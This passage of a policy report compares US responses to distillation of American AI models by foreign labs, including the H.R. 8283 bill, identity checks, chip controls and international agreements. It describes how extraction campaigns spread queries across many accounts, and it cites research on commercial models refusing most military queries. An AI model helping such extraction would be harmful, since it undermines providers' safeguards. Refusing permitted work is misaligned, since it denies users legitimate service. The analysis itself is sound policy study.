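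The panel's reasoning would make it hard for China to excuse ordinary commercial theft on security grounds. But the United States has long argued that each country decides for itself what its security requires, so it would be reluctant to ask a panel to overrule China's judgement. It needs the same argument to defend its chip controls, which China challenged at the WTO in December 2022 under the rules on trade in goods and services.

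A successful complaint might still achieve little. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. The EU avoided this problem in a TRIPS case against China because both belong to an alternative appeal arrangement, which the United States has not joined. That case, about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad, ran from February 2022 to July 2025. WTO remedies normally require a country to change its future conduct, and companies that suffered losses receive no damages.

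## Policy proposals compared

Some current proposals would have officials name and punish distillers, others would have providers check their customers more carefully, and several would limit the chips a distiller can train on. Most do not address who owns a model's answers. The proposals can be compared by what conduct each one targets, who has to act, what they must prove, whether the measure affects a company with no assets in the United States, and how much it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

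### What H.R. 8283 would punish

H.R. 8283 is the main bill in Congress about distillation. Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet any one of these conditions:

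- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions, including contractual ones;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to train or improve another model.

Under the bill, meeting one condition is enough to count as an attack, so a customer who opens an account under its real name, pays the full price and then trains a model in violation of the terms has carried one out. The provider needs only to be American and to hold enough rights to control access to the model. Those rights may be purely contractual, so it does not need a copyright or a trade secret. The bill therefore avoids the ownership problems that make private lawsuits difficult, but it also imposes federal penalties for breaching contracts that US courts might refuse to enforce.

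The bill's definition of an attack sets no minimum number of queries and doesn't require harm to national security. A doctoral student in Toronto could meet it by collecting 2,000 of Claude's answers under her own name and using them to train a small chatbot that Anthropic could call a competitor. Because the bill covers any foreign person, not just Chinese and Russian ones, officials could then put her on a public list of attackers. They would be unlikely to do so, but only their discretion would protect her. The bill would not apply to an American student who did the same, or to xAI, although Elon Musk has testified that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

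Officials could also list or sanction some resellers. The bill covers foreign companies that "knowingly and intentionally" supply accounts to help Chinese and other users bypass a provider's location restrictions. It exempts services that merely help people in those countries reach the internet to express themselves freely.

The hardest thing to prove is usually what the customer did with the answers, because the provider's logs do not record it. The bill lets officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and whether they coincided with the development of another model. It sets no standard of proof for this inference, and a company that compares its new model with Claude before launch could show most of these signs.

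### From assessment to sanctions

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to determine who has carried out attacks and who has supplied the accounts. They would also have to identify any help from foreign governments, estimate the number of attempts over the previous two calendar years, and plan a diplomatic strategy with allies. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

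The bill would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of individuals and organisations found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Names could stay on the government's website for up to five years. The bill does not provide for advance notice, a hearing or a way to ask for removal.

The committee that runs the Entity List would then have to vote on whether to add the attackers, the resellers and any affiliates in which they own at least a half share. Read literally, the bill requires this vote only for attacks that take place after the assessment is complete. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, they would finish the assessment on 30 June and the vote would be due by 30 July. The committee would have to consider attacks from the month between those dates, but not the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes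 to Alibaba in 2026, though it could consider those under its existing powers.

This may be a drafting mistake, but it could also give companies a last chance to stop. On the same timetable, Alibaba's first reported campaign, which ended on 5 June 2026, might be too old even for the public list.

The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to use IEEPA to freeze the assets of anyone the assessment identified. Unlike some sanctions laws, it does not waive IEEPA's requirement to declare an emergency first, so it appears to add little to the president's existing power. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would apparently still apply.

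A freeze would not directly hurt a Chinese laboratory with no American assets, and the public list might only confirm what Anthropic has already said about the laboratory. The bill, like the existing powers, would probably most affect companies like Alibaba and resellers in countries that cooperate with the United States.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after adopting one amendment from Huizenga, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It kept the definition of an attack and the rule on inferring an attack's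 purpose.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for 2027 on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the text but does not mention H.R. 8283. This suggests that the negotiators left H.R. 8283 out, although a news report on more than 4,000 pages of legislation could easily have omitted it. If the negotiators did leave it out, H.R. 8283 must pass by another route before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

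### Criticism of the definition and the evidence

The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, wants Congress to pass the bill with changes. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts, differ between providers, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. Maldonado would instead define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities.

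Supporters answer that the bill already protects legitimate work. *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, argues that the bill distinguishes distillation approved by the model's owner from illicit extraction. The group also sees the bill as closing a gap in chip controls, because distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from computing power they cannot buy.

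The reply about authorised distillation does not fully answer Maldonado's objection. The provider gives the authorisation and may compete with the company asking for it. By changing a paragraph of its terms, a provider could turn a permitted use into conduct that the US government may punish. Maldonado's narrower definition would still cover the main reported campaigns, since Anthropic says the laboratories used false accounts or went through resellers. It would miss a Chinese-owned company that used an honest account, but the provider can close that account without the government's help.

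Maldonado also worries about the evidence behind the public list. Officials would probably rely on what AI companies tell them, and some of the other evidence would be classified, so a wrongly named company could not easily defend itself. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence against each company named. This would help outsiders check the evidence. They could spot the doubtful dates in the September advisory's lists of models only because the NSA, CISA and FBI published the details.

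The bill bars officials from publishing a provider's confidential information without its permission, which would limit such summaries. But Anthropic has already published the dates of several campaigns and the number of exchanges, apparently without revealing its detection methods, so a useful summary seems possible.

In the spring, Just Security argued the opposite about evidence, saying that a regular report and a public list would make Entity List and sanctions decisions more open. The report could also establish how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the companies' disclosures do not show. These are good reasons to require the assessment, but not for officials to publish a name without giving the evidence for it.

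Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. Finally, Maldonado wants the government to explain how its own practice fits the rules it would impose on others. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for buying models without restrictions on lawful military use, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. The department therefore has a reason to train models that avoid those refusals.

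### Sharing information and setting standards

Providers could detect more distillation if they shared information, but they are unsure how much sharing antitrust law allows. Just Security proposes that Congress follow any new guidance from the antitrust agencies with a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust liability. Congress passed one for cybersecurity in 2015, a year after the agencies' policy statement. That statute was temporary, and Sokhansanj noted in July 2026 that Congress had extended it only until 30 September.

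Huizenga's June text would let providers report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it contains no safe harbour to protect them when they share the same information with one another.

A safe harbour does not require proof against anyone, and it can affect a laboratory in Beijing as much as one in California because the providers control the accounts. Its main risk is that honest customers flagged by mistake by one provider might lose access to all of them. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting the exchange of technical indicators, such as shared payment details, but not agreements to refuse a named customer. It could also require providers to correct information they find to be wrong.

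*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 House bill sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing between open models that also drives innovation. NIST would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

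Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind, copying American models for 5% to 10% of the cost and saving its money until the American market falters. Some of this year's evidence does not fit that theory well. Moonshot, for example, had a $150 million contract for chips in Indonesia until the remote-access rule, which seems inconsistent with deliberately staying behind. The case for the bill does not depend on the theory, because providers would benefit from better detection whatever China's strategy is.

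The larger problem may be too much guidance. Lawfare reports that the defence act for 2026 already requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states. H.R. 8283 would require another set of best practices from the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST. Maldonado proposes that NIST focus on detecting extraction, limiting abusive API use and tracing attacks to their source. That would be more useful than general advice, because companies and officials could apply the same test to the same logs. But a provider that earns revenue from distillers could ignore any voluntary standard.

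### Identity checks

Congress could instead require providers to verify who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but it never seems to have finalised the rule. According to FDD Action (2026), the Remote Access Security Act would restrict remote use of American computing power by companies linked to China and require cloud providers to check their customers.

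A similar duty for API providers would target false identities, regardless of what the customer did with the answers. It could work without a court or a foreign government, and so even against a distiller with no American assets.

The first reported Alibaba campaign shows how identity checks might help. Its operators sent about 640,000 requests a day, with only about 26 from each account. If checks had limited them to 100 accounts, each would have had to send 6,400 requests a day to collect as much. An automated system would find those accounts much more easily.

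A reseller can get around identity checks by paying real people to open accounts with real documents. Checking who owns a company is even harder, particularly when a Chinese investor holds a stake through several other firms. The checks would also require documents from every honest customer, including students, people without company papers, and people with good reason to hide their use of AI from their own government. A provider could avoid much of this burden by checking only customers whose use exceeds a certain volume, but it would need to count linked accounts together, or distillers would split their use across accounts to stay just below the limit.

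### Licences for using the strongest models

A stricter system would require a government licence before foreigners could use the most capable American models. The Commerce Department briefly did this with its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. A permanent system would give providers time to prepare, but they would still have to learn the nationality of every user.

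Congress might also need to give BIS clearer authority. In June, Representative Mike Lawler proposed adding the Remote Access Security Act to the House defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines remote access to cover a foreign person's network access to an item under US export jurisdiction, including access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The weights of an unpublished model may be such an item, although people usually discuss the bill as a measure about chips. If so, BIS could regulate a foreign customer's use of a model through an API without arguing that access is an export.

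Licensing is quick and very broad because it requires no proof of wrongdoing. A hospital in Canada would face the same restrictions as a model distiller in Beijing until someone approved the hospital. An approved list, like the one Commerce used when it relaxed the order on Mythos 5, would reduce the harm but favour large organisations that can afford to apply.

Licences would also be less effective against distillation than against misuse of a model's hacking abilities, because a distiller does not need the strongest model as its teacher and can switch providers, as Moonshot reportedly did. Requiring licences for only the top two or three models would leave many suitable teachers available, but extending the requirement to all of those teachers would cut off most of the world's customers.

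### The chip measures in the defence bill

Chip controls make distilled answers less useful, because a developer still needs hardware to train a model on them. Three chip bills had the best prospects in Congress for most of 2026. By July, they were expected to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the negotiated text includes similar measures.

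The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. American Compass, a US think tank that supports the bill, says the bill would write existing restrictions on the best chips into law. Sales of less powerful chips would be allowed only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Chinese companies already have little chance of getting a licence for these chips, so the ban would mainly stop the president from offering them to Beijing in a negotiation.

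McGuire also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS already has a remote-access rule, but it can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The new requirement might also go further, since a licence for access itself could cover rented chips that never leave the United States, which the current rule apparently doesn't cover.

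The Chip Security Act would have companies verify where their chips are. One method is to have the chip answer a signed message from a server at a known location and measure the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This rules out mainland China, but a company in Beijing may well be renting the chip in Johor, which the delay does not reveal. Tracking therefore helps against smuggling but not renting. Honest owners would bear some cost and might worry about a function that reports on their equipment.

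The MATCH Act would press allied countries to block sales of more chipmaking machines to China. Of the three proposals, only this one would mainly slow China's own chip industry. Chinese laboratories will depend more on that industry if they lose rented capacity abroad. Dutch and Japanese manufacturers would lose sales. McGuire says the negotiators softened the bill, though it would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that China can buy now.

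All of these measures depend on BIS having the people and information to enforce them. In April, the Foreign Affairs Committee also approved bills to put more export control officers abroad, raise civil fines, allow ten years to bring a case and reward whistleblowers. A reward might persuade a technician in a Malaysian data centre to report an undisclosed customer, which could help BIS more than another rule about what data centre operators must ask their customers. These bills attract less attention than the bans, but would place very little burden on legitimate users.

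### A new right in model answers

Congress could also give providers a property right in their models' answers. Unlike a contract, such a right would bind a developer who found the answers in a public dataset and never accepted any terms.

The European Union created a similar right for databases in 1996. Anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of them. In 2004, the EU's highest court held that investment in creating the data does not count, so the right would probably not protect answers that a provider's own model generates. A 2005 European Commission review found no proof that the right had increased the production of databases.

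Sokhansanj objects that a legal right in AI models' answers would let AI companies control the later use of text they did not write. The companies could keep learning from published research, open-source software and their own customers' conversations while stopping others from learning from their models. Sokhansanj would prefer to punish people for using false identities and evading blocks.

The practical objections are at least as serious. AI models' answers now appear in office documents, software and websites, often mixed with human writing. If the right applied to every answer wherever it appeared, a developer collecting public text could not know what it was allowed to use. A provider's terms also give the customer any rights that exist in the answers, so Congress would have to decide whether to take the new right away from customers who paid for them.

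An American intellectual-property right would not normally cover training in China. A provider would need China to create a matching right, or would have to wait until the model entered the United States and then prove what it was trained on. Providers would find it easiest to sue American start-ups and hardest to sue the companies that have caused the concern.

### Refusing to buy Chinese models

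Governments can stop using AI models they distrust without proving how the models were trained. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bans official use of Chinese and Russian AI systems and names DeepSeek. The wiki describes it as the first US statute to ban particular foreign AI products.

Such a ban requires only proof of where a product comes from, and it can affect a company with no American assets by taking away a customer. It is easiest to justify on security grounds, for instance when an agency would otherwise send documents to servers in China. It is a weak penalty for distillation, because a laboratory that gives its weights away earns nothing from most American users.

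Extending the ban to models derived from Chinese ones would affect many more people. An American company that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen has clearly built on a Chinese model, and an expert can often confirm this by comparing the weights. If the company trained its own model on a few thousand Qwen answers, the connection is much harder to detect. Qwen may itself have been trained on answers from Anthropic's Claude, so a strict rule could exclude an American product for material that came indirectly from another American company's model. A workable rule would probably have to cover only copied or fine-tuned weights. Contractors would still need time to replace cheap models that they run safely on their own computers.

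### Agreements between governments

A foreign government can act against a company in its own jurisdiction even if that company has no American assets. Just Security recommends that the United States work with other countries against resellers and warn Beijing directly about the consequences of further campaigns. Maldonado proposes common rules against state-backed model theft with countries such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France, since a campaign can pass through almost any of them.

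The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios. This gives them somewhere to raise the subject. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include distillation, but an incident channel could carry evidence about stolen weights.

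Presidents Obama and Xi made a comparable agreement in 2015, promising that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A similar promise would fit distillation less well, because private companies appear to run the campaigns and Beijing considers the technique legitimate.

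The United States and China might more easily agree to act against false identities and stolen files, whichever country's models were involved. China would gain some benefit as its own companies sell more access to closed models. It already forbids using fraud to obtain another business's data, and its officials told the Americans in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Honest users would lose little. But each government would have to trust the other's evidence, and the United States has so far published very little.

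### Leaving distillation lawful

Under the least restrictive policy, companies would deal with distillation through contracts and their own defences, and the United States would compete by offering better models for others to build on. Officials would still prosecute people who steal weights or return under false names after a ban, but they would not treat training on another model's answers as an offence in itself.

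American companies could publish more strong models under licences that allow distillation. Developers in Indonesia or Brazil could then lawfully distil an American model and would have less reason to choose a Chinese one. In April, the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 37 to 7 for H.R. 6996, a bill to promote exports of American AI systems, hardware and standards. The bill shares the aim of winning foreign users over to American technology, though it does not concern distillation.

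This policy would probably not stop Chinese laboratories from distilling the leading closed models, because an open model that lags behind would not offer the skills that only the best model has. Providers would also still bear the cost, and companies may invest less in developing new abilities if rivals can copy them within months. Maldonado also warns that a distilled model may keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards.

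How serious these objections are depends on how much distillation contributes. Sokhansanj proposes that a NIST centre study this before Congress adds restrictions. The centre would test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether developers could get the same benefit from models that anyone can already download. The study could use open models as both teachers and students, so it would not need the Chinese companies' cooperation. It would take time, however, and supporters of H.R. 8283 believe the damage is already happening.

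### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Conduct it targets | Who must act | Proof needed | Effect on a company with no US assets | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Distillation that uses false accounts, evades blocks or breaks terms | Commerce or State, the Entity List committee, the president | Purpose inferred from circumstances; no stated standard | Small, unless it needs American supplies or banks | Risk for foreign researchers who break terms; screening for cloud companies |
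| Safe harbour for sharing information | Coordinated false accounts | Congress or antitrust agencies, then providers | None to share; providers judge what they see | Can cut off its accounts | Low, but one provider's mistake may spread |
| NIST standards | Distillation attacks, as NIST defines them | NIST, then providers that volunteer | None | Indirect, through better defences | Low |
| API and cloud identity checks | False identities | Providers and resellers | Customer proves its identity | Can keep it out, unless it uses other people's documents | Loss of privacy; delay for every customer checked |
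| Licences for foreign access | Any foreign use of the strongest models | BIS and providers | Nationality, not wrongdoing | Can keep it out, but other models remain | Very high outside the United States |
| Chip tracking and remote-access licences | Smuggling and rented computing power | Chip owners, data centres, BIS | Location of the chip; identity of the customer | Strong if it depends on American chips | Moderate for data centres and their customers |
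| New right in model answers | Copying or training on answers | Congress, then providers in court | Which model the answers came from | Very small | High for open developers and anyone collecting public text |
| Procurement ban | None; it excludes products by origin | Agencies and contractors | Origin of the product or weights | Loses government customers | Low for a named product; high if it covers all derived models |
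| Agreement between governments | Theft and false identities, if both sides agree | Both governments | Evidence the other government accepts | Potentially the strongest | Low |
| Lawful distillation and open competition | Only theft and unauthorised access | Providers and open-model developers | Ordinary proof in court | None intended beyond company defences | Lowest; providers bear the loss |
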